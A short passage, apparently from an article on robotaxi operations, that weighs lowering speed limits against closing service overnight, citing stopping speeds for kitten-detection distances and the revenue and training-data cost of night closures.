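Slowing the cars down often restricts a service less than closing it. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car that first detects a kitten at 25 metres can stop in time from 52 km/h, and one that detects it at 15 metres can stop from 39 km/h. An operator could apply the lower limit only on streets where its own tests show short detection distances.

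Closing from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. removes a third of the hours when a robotaxi could earn money. It also means fewer night recordings for training. Tesla can still collect them from customers' cars, but an operator with only a robotaxi fleet would need to run supervised drives while its service is closed.
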